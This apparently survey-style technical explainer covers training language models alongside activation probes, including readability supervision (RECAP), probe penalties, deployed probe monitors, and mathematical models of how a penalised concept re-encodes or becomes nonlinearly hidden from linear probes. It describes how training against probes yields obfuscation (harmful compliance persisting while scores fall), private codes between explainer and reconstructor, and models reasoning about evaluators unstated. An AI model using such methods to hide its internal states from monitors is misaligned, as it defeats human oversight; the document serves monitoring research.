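# Training Language Models So That Their Internal States Are Easier to Monitor

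## Probes, and two opposite ways to train a model with one

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To produce each token, the network computes long lists of numbers. These hold information that the text may not show, such as whether a request is dangerous or a statement is false. Researchers read some of this information with a probe, a small classifier that takes the numbers as input. They usually fit the probe to a finished model, without changing the model.

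Newer work, mostly from 2025 and 2026, uses probes in the model's own training, either to keep chosen information readable or to train an unwanted behaviour out of the model using the probe's score. The central difficulty is that both kinds of training change the numbers the probe reads, so the behaviour may go away, or it may stay while the probe stops detecting it.

### Activations, probes and AUROC

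A language model passes text through a stack of layers, several dozen in a typical large model. At each layer it computes one vector for each token. This vector is called an activation, written h, and has d entries, where d is usually in the thousands. Each activation also carries information about earlier tokens, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out, so a probe at the end of a sentence can detect information about the whole sentence.

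A linear probe turns an activation into a single score:

z = w·h + b

Here w is a vector of d weights, b is a number, and w·h is the sum of the products of matching entries. A positive z means the probe detects the concept. To fit a probe, researchers collect texts with and without the concept, run the model on them, record the activations at one layer, and adjust w and b until the scores separate the two groups. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), converts the score z into a probability.

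Suppose d = 2 and the concept is harmfulness. Three harmless texts give the activations (0, 0), (2, 2) and (4, 4), and three harmful texts give (3, 0), (5, 2) and (7, 4). A probe with w = (1, −1) and b = −1.5 computes h₁ − h₂ − 1.5. Every harmful text scores 1.5, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of 0.82, and every harmless text scores −1.5.

A simpler way to find a direction for a concept is the difference of means, which is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. In the example, the harmful texts average (5, 2) and the harmless ones (2, 2), so the difference is (3, 0), which points along the first coordinate. Scoring texts by that coordinate works less well than using the probe. The harmless texts get 0, 2 and 4 and the harmful ones 3, 5 and 7, so one harmless text outranks one harmful text. This happens because the two coordinates vary together for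 reasons unrelated to harm, and only the probe subtracts this shared variation.

The difference of means describes how activations change when the concept is present. A probe is fitted to detect the concept, and the direction that detects it best is not necessarily the best one to train on. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, tested this on an image classifier that tells landbirds from waterbirds. In the training photographs the background always matched the bird, so the classifier could succeed by relying on the background. They penalised this dependence. Accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was then about 90% when the penalty used the difference of means and about 80% when it used the direction of a fitted probe.

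The usual measure of a monitor's quality is AUROC, the chance that the monitor scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The example has nine pairs of one harmful and one harmless text. The probe orders all nine correctly, so its AUROC is 1.0. The difference of means orders eight correctly, so its AUROC is 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value well below that means the monitor tends to rank negative examples above positive ones.

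AUROC is also the area under a curve that plots the share of positives caught against the share of negatives wrongly flagged, hence the name "area under the receiver operating characteristic". It averages over all thresholds, including many that no developer would use because they raise too many false alarms. A monitor that flags 1% of harmless requests raises ten thousand false alarms for every million of them. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic therefore measured the area on a logarithmic scale, over false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%.

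### Probes in deployed systems

Developers like probes because they require little extra computation. The model computes its activations anyway, so a linear probe adds little more than one weighted sum per token. The main alternative is to have a language model read the conversation and judge it. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025), a study from OpenAI, describes the tradeoff. A language model can judge text without any labelled examples but uses extra computation for every judgement, whereas a probe may need a large labelled dataset first.

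In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google study probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes had error rates comparable to those of Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a judge, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending the least certain 8% of cases to Flash brought the error below that of either monitor alone, though with wide error bars. The work informed the probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens and was trained only on short prompts missed 99% of the attacks placed inside very long ones, while the design the team selected missed 3%. Their techniques did little against attackers who adapt to the monitor.

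Anthropic started working on probes because separate filters were expensive. Screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku raised the cost of running the model by about 25%. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes did as well as a dedicated classifier 2% of the model's size, with almost no added computation, but they had not yet tested the probes against people attacking them directly. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports such tests on the next system, in which a linear probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage that combines a probe with a separate classifier. This system costs a fortieth as much to run as the team's earlier single large classifier, and it flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial run. Over 1,700 hours of organised attacks produced no single method that drew fully detailed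 answers to all eight test questions. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was deploying probes to flag misuse of Claude in real time.

These systems all rely on the probe's fixed weights matching the activations of the model it monitors. Further training changes those activations, and if a developer includes the probe in that training, the changes depend on the probe.

### The general loss

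Most methods that train a model together with a monitor fit one formula. Write θ for the model's weights, p₀ for the token probabilities of the starting model and p for those of the model in training. The loss is then

L(θ) = task loss + λ × monitor term + β × KL(p₀ ‖ p)

The task loss is the ordinary training objective, such as predicting the next token or earning a reward. The monitor term depends on a probe's output, and λ sets that term's weight. Fel and colleagues derive the first two parts from a stricter problem, in which training minimises the task loss subject to a cap on how far the model may violate a rule about its internal representations. The weighted sum is a practical substitute, but a finite λ does not guarantee that the model stays under the cap.

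The last part is the KL anchor, which keeps the model close to where it started. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(p₀ ‖ p) = Σ p₀(v) ln[p₀(v)/p(v)]

with the sum running over every possible next token v. This version is the forward KL, because it averages over the starting model's probabilities, and it grows large when the trained model gives very little probability to tokens that the starting model considered likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If the starting model gives two tokens 0.5 each and the trained model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.51 nats. The anchor has a price of its own, since it can also hold back changes that the developer wants.

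Many of the experiments update the model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each original weight matrix and learns a correction to it. The correction is the product of two much thinner matrices, so training adjusts only a small fraction of the usual number of parameters.

Some methods use only part of the formula. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) combines a task loss with a monitor term but has no anchor. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon et al., 2026) omits the task loss, so the model changes only in response to the probe, and only the anchor limits that change. Its anchor is computed on ordinary, harmless exchanges, which protects the model's general abilities while letting its answers to harmful requests change.

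### Readability supervision and probe penalties

"Training on probes" can refer to either of two loss terms based on the probe, which push the model in opposite directions but are often conflated. Readability supervision, also called a legibility regularizer, lowers the loss when the probe is correct. A probe penalty lowers the loss when the probe's score stays below the detection threshold.

Dingeto's method, RECAP, is an example of readability supervision. It attaches linear heads, which are probes trained along with the model, to one of the model's layers. Each head predicts a fact from outside the model, such as whether a given word occurs in the text. The monitor term is the heads' cross-entropy error, which for a single yes-or-no fact is −ln σ(z) when the fact holds and −ln(1 − σ(z)) when it does not. Training adjusts the heads and the model together to lower this error, so the model's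 activations change until a linear probe can recover the facts.

A head and a model that train together can develop an encoding that works only for that head, so the head's success is weak evidence that the content is decodable by other probes. Dingeto therefore counts content as decodable only if a new probe, fitted to the trained model, can decode it, and reports only figures from such independent probes.

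Libon and colleagues use a probe penalty. At each step the model writes answers to a set of prompts, and the probes score the activation at every token of those answers. For one probe, the monitor term is the average over tokens of

max(0, 1 + z)

The method applies a hinge function to the probe's score, which is zero when the score is −1 or lower and rises linearly above that. With several probes, the method adds up their terms. The gradient passes through the probe, so each update directly changes the model's weights to lower the score.

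In the two-dimensional example, the same change in an activation can lower the penalty and raise the cross-entropy. A harmful text with z = 1.5 has a penalty of 2.5 but a cross-entropy of only 0.20, because the probe classifies it correctly. If training moves that text's activation until z = −2.5, the penalty falls to zero and the cross-entropy rises to 2.58.

We also can't tell from a penalty of zero how the model has changed, because at least two quite different changes produce it. In one, the model stops writing harmful text and its activations become the harmless ones: (0, 0), (2, 2) and (4, 4). In the other, the model writes the same harmful text as before, but training has added 4 to the second coordinate whenever the text is harmful. The activations are then (3, 4), (5, 6) and (7, 8), the original probe gives each −2.5, and the penalty is again zero.

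The second change is obfuscation, in which the monitor detects less of a concept that is still there. Fel and colleagues prefer the word circumvention, because obfuscation can suggest an intention to hide, whereas training only makes whatever changes lower the loss. The penalty does not distinguish between the two outcomes, which some researchers consider a reason never to train on interpretability tools. Experimenters have to measure the behaviour separately. Libon and colleagues did so and saw both outcomes. When they trained against probes with fixed weights, the scores fell but the models kept complying with harmful requests. Harmful compliance fell along with the scores when the researchers kept updating the probes during training.

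Under readability supervision the probe and the model lower the same loss, whereas in the updating scheme of Libon and colleagues their objectives conflict. Each update of the probe reduces its mistakes on a fixed set of labelled examples, run through the current model, and each update of the model then lowers the scores that the improved probe gives. Readability supervision does not train the model to behave differently, so a model can be perfectly readable and as harmful as before, and the developer still has to act on the probe's output.

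### Five levels of monitoring

After the obfuscating change in the example, the original probe ranks every harmful text below every harmless one, so its AUROC is 0. A new linear probe with w = (−1, 1) and b = −0.5 scores the harmful texts 0.5 and the harmless ones −0.5, so its AUROC is 1. Harmfulness is therefore "still monitorable" in this model if that means with a new probe, but not if it means with the original one.

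Fel and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire removed this ambiguity by defining five levels, ordered by how much of the original monitor may change.

| Level | Monitor of the trained model | What may differ from the original probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original probe | Nothing |
| 2 | Linear refit | The weights |
| 3 | Nonlinear refit | The weights and the type of probe |
| 4 | Another layer | The weights, the type of probe and the layer |
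| 5 | Another model | Everything, including the model that does the reading |

A developer can keep using a probe that passes at level 1 without changing it. At level 2 or 3, the developer has to notice that the old probe has failed, and then needs labelled examples to fit a new one. Level 5 covers a separate model that judges the input or the output, so success there is not evidence that the trained model's own activations are readable.

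In the bird classifier, the answer changes from level to level. Fel and colleagues used LEACE, a method for erasing a concept, to remove the background at layer 9 while the network continued training. LEACE makes the average activation the same for land and water backgrounds, which removes the difference that linear probes depend on. At that layer, the original direction detected the background with an AUROC of 0.44, and a refitted linear probe reached 0.59, not far above guessing. A nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Two layers later, the network had turned the information back into a form that linear probes could read. A researcher who stopped at level 2 would have reported that the background was nearly gone, although the network still held it almost intact.

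When the same team trained the language model Mistral 7B against a harmfulness probe for 400 updates, the gap was between levels 1 and 2. The original probe ended with an AUROC of 0.30, while refitted linear probes reached 0.83 to 0.87 across the layers.

### Written reasoning is a different surface

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Findings about monitoring this text do not carry over to monitoring activations, or vice versa. Anyone can read a chain of thought without a probe, but it may omit information that the model's activations still encode.

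Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports tests on the model's internals separately from tests of how far the model can control its written thinking. Mythos 5.1 was among the models best able to control their written thinking of those Anthropic had tested, which the company took as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

Some evidence suggests that a model's text and activations do not always match. Anthropic has built a tool that translates activations into English, and used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. According to The Decoder, such translations suggest that models think about their evaluator without saying so. These translations are weaker evidence than a probe tested on labelled examples, because the tool is trained to write English from which a second network can rebuild the activation, and text that allows this can still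 contain false details. Dingeto tested a publicly released translator for the model Qwen-2.5-7B by changing one specific claim in its translations at a time. The quality of the rebuilt activation depended detectably on only about 2% of the claims, though this figure is probably an undercount.

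## Mathematical models of how a penalised concept moves

A model can lower a probe's score by changing its text or by changing the activations behind it. Fel and colleagues show that these two ways correspond to separate parts of the penalty's gradient. They then use small networks to study what happens to a concept when training blocks the direction that encoded it. The concept can move to another direction, survive in a form that no linear probe can detect, or disappear from the layer.

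### The two parts of the gradient

Write p(a) for the probability that the model produces the answer a, and s(a) for the cost the probe assigns to that answer. The expected cost is

C = Σ p(a) s(a)

summed over all possible answers. Both factors depend on the model's weights, so by the product rule the gradient (the list of derivatives with respect to those weights, written ∇) has two parts:

∇C = Σ s(a) ∇p(a) + Σ p(a) ∇s(a)

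The sum containing ∇p(a) changes how often the model gives each answer. Since ∇p(a) equals p(a) ∇ln p(a), this sum is an average over answers the model samples, and training can estimate it without differentiating the probe. Reinforcement learning with the score as reward uses only this part of the gradient.

The sum containing ∇s(a) changes an answer's score by changing the model's activations while the text stays the same. It is present only when the probe takes its input from the model being trained and the developer lets gradients pass through the probe.

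Suppose a dangerous answer has probability 0.5 and penalty 2, and a safe answer has probability 0.5 and penalty 0. The expected penalty is 1. Training can reduce it to 0.5 by halving either the probability of the dangerous answer or that answer's penalty. In the second case, the model gives the dangerous answer as often as before.

Blocking the gradient at the probe removes the ∇s(a) part from each update, but the activations still change, because any update to the answer probabilities changes the model's weights and therefore its activations. If a frozen reader scores the text instead, only a change in the text can change the score. In the team's language-model experiments, the original probe lost most of its accuracy when gradients passed through it.

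### Re-encoding in a two-layer linear model

The stronger the penalty on a direction, the less information passes along it. Fel and colleagues model the extreme case as a projection that deletes the direction, and work out how the network responds as it keeps learning its task.

Their simplest network has two layers. Its input x consists of some core features, which the model should use, and one unwanted feature u. The network computes

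z = Wx, h = Pz, ŷ = w·h

where ŷ is the prediction and w holds the weights of the output head, not those of a probe. The projection is P = I − AAᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and the columns of A are perpendicular unit vectors along the directions that encode u. The team first trains the network without P until it predicts as well as a linear model can. They then insert P, keep it fixed, and continue training W and w.

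Let the loss be half the squared error, with e = y − ŷ for the error on one example. The column of W that multiplies u, written W_u, determines how the network encodes the unwanted feature. Changing an entry of this column changes the prediction by u times the matching entry of Pw, so gradient descent moves the column at the rate

dW_u/dt = E[e u] × Pw

where E[·] is the average over examples. E[e u] is the task's remaining need for the concept, and it is zero once the error no longer correlates with u. Pw is the part of the head that survives the projection. The network reads its core features through Pw, so Pw is not zero.

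This example of one update uses a single core feature c, independent of u. Both features have mean 0 and variance 1, and the correct answer is y = c + 0.5u. After ordinary training, the hidden layer is z = (c, u) and the head is w = (1, 0.5). The projection deletes the second coordinate, leaving h = (c, 0) and the prediction ŷ = c. The error is now 0.5u, the need is 0.5, and Pw = (1, 0) has length 1. With a step size of 0.1, the update adds 0.1 × 0.5 × (1, 0) to W_u, changing it from (0, 1) to (0.05, 1).

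The head now receives h = (c + 0.05u, 0), so the model uses the unwanted feature u again, with a weight of 0.05. The need has fallen to 0.45. If the head stays fixed, each later update closes a tenth of the remaining gap, and the model regains 90% of its former reliance on u within 22 updates. The old encoding, the 1 in the second coordinate, never changes because no gradient passes through the projection along that direction.

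The new encoding starts to grow at once because its growth rate does not depend on how much of it already exists. In the example, c and u now share the first coordinate, so a second projection that removed u from it would also delete c. In the team's larger simulations, the two directions slowly separate again as the head keeps changing.

If u is independent of the core features, the model can recover its lost accuracy only by using u again. If they are correlated, it can also rely more on the core features, which it does early in training, before it shifts weight back to u. Stopping training between these two stages preserves part of the benefit. At a correlation of 0.95, the best stopping point leaves the model with 53% of its original reliance on u and only 2.1% of the loss caused by the projection. With no correlation, the model would have to regain about 86% of its original reliance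 to reach the same loss. These figures come from a simplified version of the equations with constant rates of learning.

### Residual networks

Transformers have many blocks, each of which adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream:

rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + fᵢ(rᵢ₋₁)

Suppose a projection is applied to the residual stream rⱼ after block j. Each block only adds to the stream, so the derivative of rⱼ with respect to any earlier rᵢ includes an identity term, which passes the gradient back unchanged. Fel and colleagues show that training therefore pushes every block below the projection in the same way, to write the concept along directions that later layers already read. They approximate the network above the projection as linear to get a formula as simple as the one for two layers.

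Far less of the old encoding is frozen here, because only the last block's output weights are fixed along the deleted direction. Earlier blocks can still pass information to each other along that direction, and blocks above the projection can write to it again. Attention can also bring the concept in from other tokens.

### Refitting and nonlinear encoding

A new linear encoding is easy to find, so a developer might refit the projection periodically and delete the concept wherever it reappears. Fel and colleagues tried this in a small residual network with one block of ReLU units below the projection and one above. A ReLU unit outputs its input when it is positive and zero otherwise. The network could reach an accuracy of 0.806 on its yes-no task by using the unwanted feature, and at most 0.652 without it.

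With refits every 20, 50 or 100 steps, the network rebuilt a linear encoding of the feature between them. A linear probe predicted the feature with an R² (the share of its variance explained) of 0.90 to 0.93. Deleting the feature again cut accuracy to about 0.50, which is below 0.652 because the rebuilt encoding shared its direction with core features, as in the two-layer model.

With refits every 10 steps or fewer, the linear probe's R² stayed at or below 0.014, while a nonlinear probe still reached 0.99. The linear probe alone would therefore have wrongly suggested that the feature was gone. The network was also still using the feature, since its accuracy right after a fresh deletion was 0.80. Comparing accuracy after a fresh deletion with the best accuracy possible without the feature reveals continued use even when no probe detects it.

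These results come from a single random seed and make the boundary between the two regimes look sharper than it is. In a separate run with five seeds and refits every 20 steps, the network rebuilt the feature linearly for the first few hundred steps, then switched to the other regime. By step 800 at the latest, accuracy after a fresh deletion was within 0.01 of the maximum in every seed. Refitting every 20 steps can therefore produce either outcome, depending partly on how long training continues.

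The nonlinear route is slower because the model has to learn both a nonlinear encoding and a matching way to decode it. Strengthening the encoding barely lowers the loss until some later layer can decode it, and learning to decode it helps little while the encoding is weak. When the team removed the block above the projection, leaving only a linear head, accuracy fell to chance under repeated refitting.

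An experiment on a small language model gives some independent support. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained the 70-million-parameter model Pythia-70M to make its activations on memorised passages similar to those on unmemorised ones along a probe's direction, which they refitted every 25 steps. In the version that averaged activations over all tokens, a new linear probe had an accuracy of 0.548 at the third layer, close to chance on their measure. The best nonlinear classifier reached 0.789, though luck may have raised this figure because it is the highest from several types of classifier.

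### Why linear readers miss a product

The nonlinear encoding in the toy network is approximately a product of the unwanted feature and a core feature. Suppose the core feature c and the unwanted feature u are each +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and a layer carries c and the product q = cu. The pair (c, q) is (1, 1) or (−1, −1) when u is +1, and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) when u is −1. The pair averages (0, 0) in both cases, so every linear score has the same mean whether u is +1 or −1.

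The groups differ in their covariance because c and q have the same sign when u is +1 and opposite signs when u is −1. A reader that multiplies them recovers the feature, because cq = c²u = u. A ReLU layer can also compute this product, which in this example equals ½(|c + q| − |c − q|). Each absolute value takes two ReLU units, since |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t).

ReLU layers also produce such products without being trained to. If a unit computes ReLU(c + u), the part of its output that changes sign with u is

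½(u + m), where m = cu / max(|c|, |u|)

Deleting the linear encoding removes u and leaves m, which has the same sign as the product and is uncorrelated with u when the features are independent and symmetric. Fel and colleagues found that a nonlinear probe already predicted u with an R² of 0.94 to 0.95 in untrained networks with the linear encoding deleted. Frequent refitting made this existing encoding about three times as strong and trained the next block to read it.

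The underlying result about linear readers is older. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation. The proof in one direction is short. For a convex loss such as cross-entropy, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at that class's average score. If all classes have the same average activation, they have the same average score, and a constant guess can do as well. Their erasure method, which the bird experiment used, makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change:

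r(h) = h − S⁺QS(h − μ)

μ is the average activation. The matrix S rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, Q keeps only the directions correlated with the concept, and S⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula doesn't make the classes' covariances equal, so a product of two activations can still be correlated with the concept.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that two groups can have the same average score and still give an AUROC other than 0.5, because AUROC depends on rankings rather than means. For example, if one group scores 1, 1 and −2 and the other scores 0, 0 and 0, both average zero, but the AUROC is 0.67. A linear probe's AUROC can therefore be slightly above 0.5 even when linear erasure has succeeded.

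The theorem's implications for later layers are also limited. Fel and colleagues show that a head with a single linear output gains nothing from the product encoding. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) proves a similar result for two-class downstream classifiers under certain assumptions, but finds that with more classes the predictions can reveal the erased concept completely. A language model's output layer chooses among many thousands of tokens, so the guarantee for a single output does not directly apply to it.

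### Tests on the bird classifier

The bird classifier is a check on a larger, pretrained network, the image model DINOv2. The penalties in these experiments apply to how much the output depends on the background, not to a probe's score. The simplest, called Gradient, is the squared slope of the output as the activation moves along the background direction. Ordinary training gave 51.6% accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. Fel and colleagues obtained 93% to 97.7% by applying penalties at the last layer and training the whole network.

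They saw re-encoding when they penalised a fixed direction. The classifier improved, but the difference of means for the background moved away from the penalised direction. They then recomputed the direction periodically from 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds. Recomputing it every 50 steps kept up with the movement, and worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to about 95% and stayed there. When they recomputed it only every 5,000 steps, the classifier began relying on the background again between updates.

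The shared direction that the linear model predicts also appeared. While the team applied LEACE at the last layer, refitting it at every step, the background direction turned towards the direction that separates the two kinds of bird. The cosine between them (0 for perpendicular directions, 1 for identical ones) rose from 0.04 to 0.39 in DINOv2 and from 0.14 to 0.44 in ResNet-50, another image network.

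Erasure, which does not follow from the projection model, occurred with a penalty called Gradient × Input. This penalty squares the product of the output's slope along the background direction and the activation's coordinate along that direction. The product is zero if the classifier ignores the background or if the network stops encoding it. In DINOv2, the average activations for land and water backgrounds merged within each class of bird. The AUROC of refitted linear and nonlinear probes fell from 0.98 to 0.84 in both cases, so the erasure was partial. In ResNet-50, the background stayed linearly readable under the same penalty.

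The team could control which of the two happened by scaling the gradient through the activation's coordinate. When that gradient was at or near zero, the background stayed as readable as after ordinary training. When it exceeded a critical value, the original probe abruptly failed, and this value was lower for stronger penalties.

Whether a concept counts as erased also depends on the probe used to test for it. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) warns that a weak nonlinear probe underestimates how much of the concept remains. The paper reports each nonlinear probe's highest accuracy across three training runs from different starting points.

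The clearest case of nonlinear encoding was the LEACE experiment at layer 9, where only a nonlinear probe could still recover the background well. Fel and colleagues found that the covariances of the land and water activations had different orientations there, as the theory predicts. This shows that the covariance held the information, but it doesn't show that the network used the toy model's exact product.

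Other runs fit the theory less well, or show that none of these changes is inevitable. At layer 9, the penalties on dependence left the original background direction with an AUROC of 0.98 to 1.0, while worst-group accuracy reached 85.9% to 93.8%, so the classifier had largely stopped using the background even though its encoding had not moved. Frequent refitting does not always produce a nonlinear encoding either. In the team's language-model runs on harmfulness, including one that refitted the probe after every update, nonlinear probes scored only 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC higher than linear ones, about the same as without any penalty.

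### Which monitor recovers each form

Each form leaves different information at the penalised layer, so each needs a different level of monitor.

| Form | What remains at the layer | Monitor that recovers the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Re-encoding | Different averages, along a new direction | Linear refit (level 2) |
| Nonlinear encoding | Equal averages but different covariances | Nonlinear refit (level 3), or a probe placed after a later layer has decoded it (level 4) |
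| Erasure | Little or nothing | None at that layer |

A refitted probe can also fail in a way that looks like erasure. After training a model against a probe's direction, Rupa and Andy fitted a new linear probe at the deepest layer and tested it on unseen passages. Its accuracy was 0. Reversing its answers would have made them all correct, so the layer still contained the information. They recommend reporting the larger of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy.

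The match between forms and monitors may not hold for large language models. The derivations describe a projection in small or simplified networks, whereas a real probe penalty has finite strength and competes with other terms in the loss. Fel and colleagues also state that their list of forms may be incomplete. A concept could spread across layers or tokens, or combine with several core features at once. Suppose a layer carries two core features c₁ and c₂ together with the triple product c₁c₂u, where c₁, c₂ and u are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1. The averages and covariances are then the same for both values of u, so a probe that multiplies features in pairs would not detect it. A probe would have to multiply three features at a time to recover u.

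## Experiments that train a model to be readable

Unlike a probe penalty, readability supervision does not push a model to encode a concept where a probe cannot detect it, but it can still fail. A badly designed loss can decrease without making the activations any easier to read, and a perfectly readable concept can have no effect on what the model does. Both happened in Dingeto's experiments with RECAP, the most detailed test of the idea so far.

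### What RECAP trains

RECAP stands for Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors. In the notation of the general loss, it minimises

L(θ, φ) = language-modelling loss + λ × head loss

over the model's weights θ and the heads' weights φ at the same time. On ordinary text the head loss has two parts. For each of K common words, a head predicts whether the word occurs in the last 64 tokens. Another head predicts which of these words stood eight tokens earlier. A program can look up both answers in the text, so nobody has to label anything.

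Simpler or emptier activations do not make the answers easier to predict, because the answers come from outside the model. After training, Dingeto sets the heads aside and counts only new linear probes, fitted on held-out text, as evidence. Dingeto fits these probes on the first 80% of the held-out sequences and scores them on the last 20%.

The first test used small transformers trained from scratch on 120,000 stories built from a template. Each story gives a character's name, a place and an object, then reaches a fixed sentence where the probes read the activation, and afterwards mentions an activity and an ending. The activation at that sentence can hold the three earlier facts but not the two later ones, because the model has not processed them yet. A second template, set in a marketplace, also has three facts before the reading point and two after it.

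In all five runs across the two templates, new probes decoded the facts that the heads had trained on with 100% accuracy, and the loss rose by 0.001 nats. The heads decoded nothing about the later facts, which rules out a leak from later text.

Dingeto then continued training Pythia-160M, a pretrained model with 160 million parameters, on 500 million tokens, with heads reading layer 6. New probes for 8 or 64 designated words reached an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 on a control model trained on the same text without heads. Moving the heads to layer 9 gave 0.95 to 0.98, so the result is not specific to layer 6.

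### When the heads' loss falls and nothing becomes readable

With 512 words, the plain version of the method failed. The heads' loss went down, but new probes showed that nothing had become decodable. Most of the 512 words are rare, so a head can get a low loss by always predicting that the word is absent.

Suppose a word occurs in 1% of the 64-token windows. A head that outputs a probability of 0.01 for every activation has an average cross-entropy of only 0.056 nats. A perfect head would reduce the loss by no more than that, so this loss does little to train the model to encode the word.

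Dingeto removed this shortcut by class balancing, which multiplies the loss on each positive example by the inverse of the word's frequency, up to a limit of 100. In the example, the weight is 100 and the best constant guess now has a loss of about 1.38 nats, so encoding the word can reduce the loss by roughly 25 times as much as before. With balancing, new probes reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99 on all 512 words.

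Balancing also helped with 64 words. Under the plain loss, the AUROC fell to between 0.79 and 0.81, about the level of the control, once λ was reduced from 1 to 0.3. The heads' own loss would not have revealed this failure. The balanced loss gave an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99 even at a λ of 0.1. Predicting the word eight tokens earlier never needed balancing, and new probes still named that word correctly 95% of the time at a λ of 0.03. Targets on which a constant guess scores badly are therefore a better choice for developers.

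### Private codes between two networks

Dingeto developed RECAP to solve a problem with written explanations of activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the method behind Anthropic's tool for translating activations into English. The method trains two networks together, an explainer that describes an activation in text and a reconstructor that rebuilds the activation from that text.

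Dingeto checked whether each claim in such explanations was true, meaning that it matched the story, and whether it was grounded, meaning that changing that claim alone made the rebuilt activation noticeably worse. A claim that is grounded but false is a warning sign, because the reconstructor is using the wording to recover something other than what the claim means.

In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, but the explanation placed her at a market with a mirror. The activation rebuilt from that explanation still scored 0.94, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Changing "market" or "mirror" lowered the score by about 0.1, while changing "Mia", the one true detail, lowered it by only 0.01. The two networks were using the false words to pass information between them.

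Dingeto calls this a private code and found one in each of the five runs with ordinary training. The share of grounded claims exceeded the share of true claims by 0.30 to 0.80. In the marketplace stories, one code used the place in the sentence reserved for a fact the story had not yet mentioned.

Dingeto tested for a code by replacing the reconstructor with one that had never seen the explainer's output. Where the original pair had used a code, the share of grounded claims fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims stayed grounded, whereas a reconstructor that was simply weaker would have relied less on them too. Another reconstructor, trained on differently phrased sentences, gave the same pattern to within about 0.05. Fitting new probes after RECAP similarly tests whether a reader that took no part in the training can recover the content.

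### Why training towards the reconstruction destroys content

One way to try to fix the explanations without adding heads is to reward the explainer for grounded claims. When Dingeto did this, the explainer's score rose, but the gain came from merging and rearranging sentences in ways that changed what the metric counted. A separate check of individual claims found no improvement.

Another option is to train the model itself so that its activations move closer to their reconstructions, but this destroys information. Suppose an activation is (a, b) and the explanation conveys only a, so the reconstruction is (a, 0). The squared distance between the two is b². Training the explainer could reduce this distance by getting b into the text. Training the model instead shrinks b to zero, which makes the reconstruction exact but erases whatever b encoded.

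Dingeto observed this collapse at every strength of the training term. Newly fitted probes also lost accuracy, so the content had not merely moved to another direction. The model's perplexity, a measure of its error in predicting text, did not change, so the usual performance figures would not have revealed the collapse. Keeping a fixed probe as the reference also fails, because ordinary drift soon makes the probe useless.

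RECAP avoids the collapse because an activation without the designated content gives a high head loss. No private code appeared in any of the five RECAP runs on the story and marketplace models, and newly trained explainers stated the designated facts correctly almost every time. No codes appeared even when the heads covered only one of the three earlier facts, although this test used one template and one random seed. Dingeto had expected the codes to move to the uncovered facts and does not know why they didn't.

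On Pythia-160M the improvement was partial. About 44% to 46% of the words the explainer reported were in the passage, compared with 6% or less for the control. Grounded claims still outnumbered true ones, but the gap was 0.33 instead of 0.42. The activations also held more information than the explainer expressed. When both found the same share of the words, a probe was right about 80% of the time and the explainer 44% to 63%. A larger reconstructor did not close this gap, so the probe is the better of the two for monitoring.

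### Checking claims against the activation

A probe that can decode a fact can also be used to check an explanation's claims about that fact. In the story setting, Dingeto flagged every claim that a probe contradicted with more than 90% confidence. On the ordinary model, this monitor caught only 27 of 733 false claims about the earlier facts. All 27 flags were correct, but the probe's confidence was too low to judge 63% of the claims. On the RECAP model, its confidence was high enough to judge every claim, and the explanations contained no false claims about those facts. The monitor could therefore judge more claims with RECAP, but because there were no false claims to catch, the experiment can't show how well it detects errors on the RECAP model.

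Pythia-160M allows that test because its explainer still made many mistakes. The AUROC for telling true claims from false ones was 0.96 with RECAP and 0.82 for the control. At the chosen threshold, the RECAP monitor caught 93% of the false claims, and 87% of the claims it flagged were false.

A harder version of the test replaced true words in the explanations with the false words that lowered the reconstruction score least. The score fell about 87% less than it would have with random false words, so it was almost useless for detecting the changes. The RECAP probe still separated true from false with an AUROC of 0.95, while the control's probe fell to 0.51. Both probes read activations that the text edits could not alter, so the difference came from what the activations contained. Protecting activations from tampering is therefore not enough by itself to make a probe reliable. The experiment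 did not test attacks on the activations themselves.

### The limits of RECAP

The benefit covers only designated content. For words just outside the heads' list, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.66 with RECAP and 0.70 without it. In the story setting, designating some facts made the others harder to decode, though not on Pythia-160M. A developer therefore has to know in advance which facts a monitor will need.

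The benefit also fades when the heads are gone. Dingeto trained the RECAP model further without them and fitted new probes at each checkpoint.

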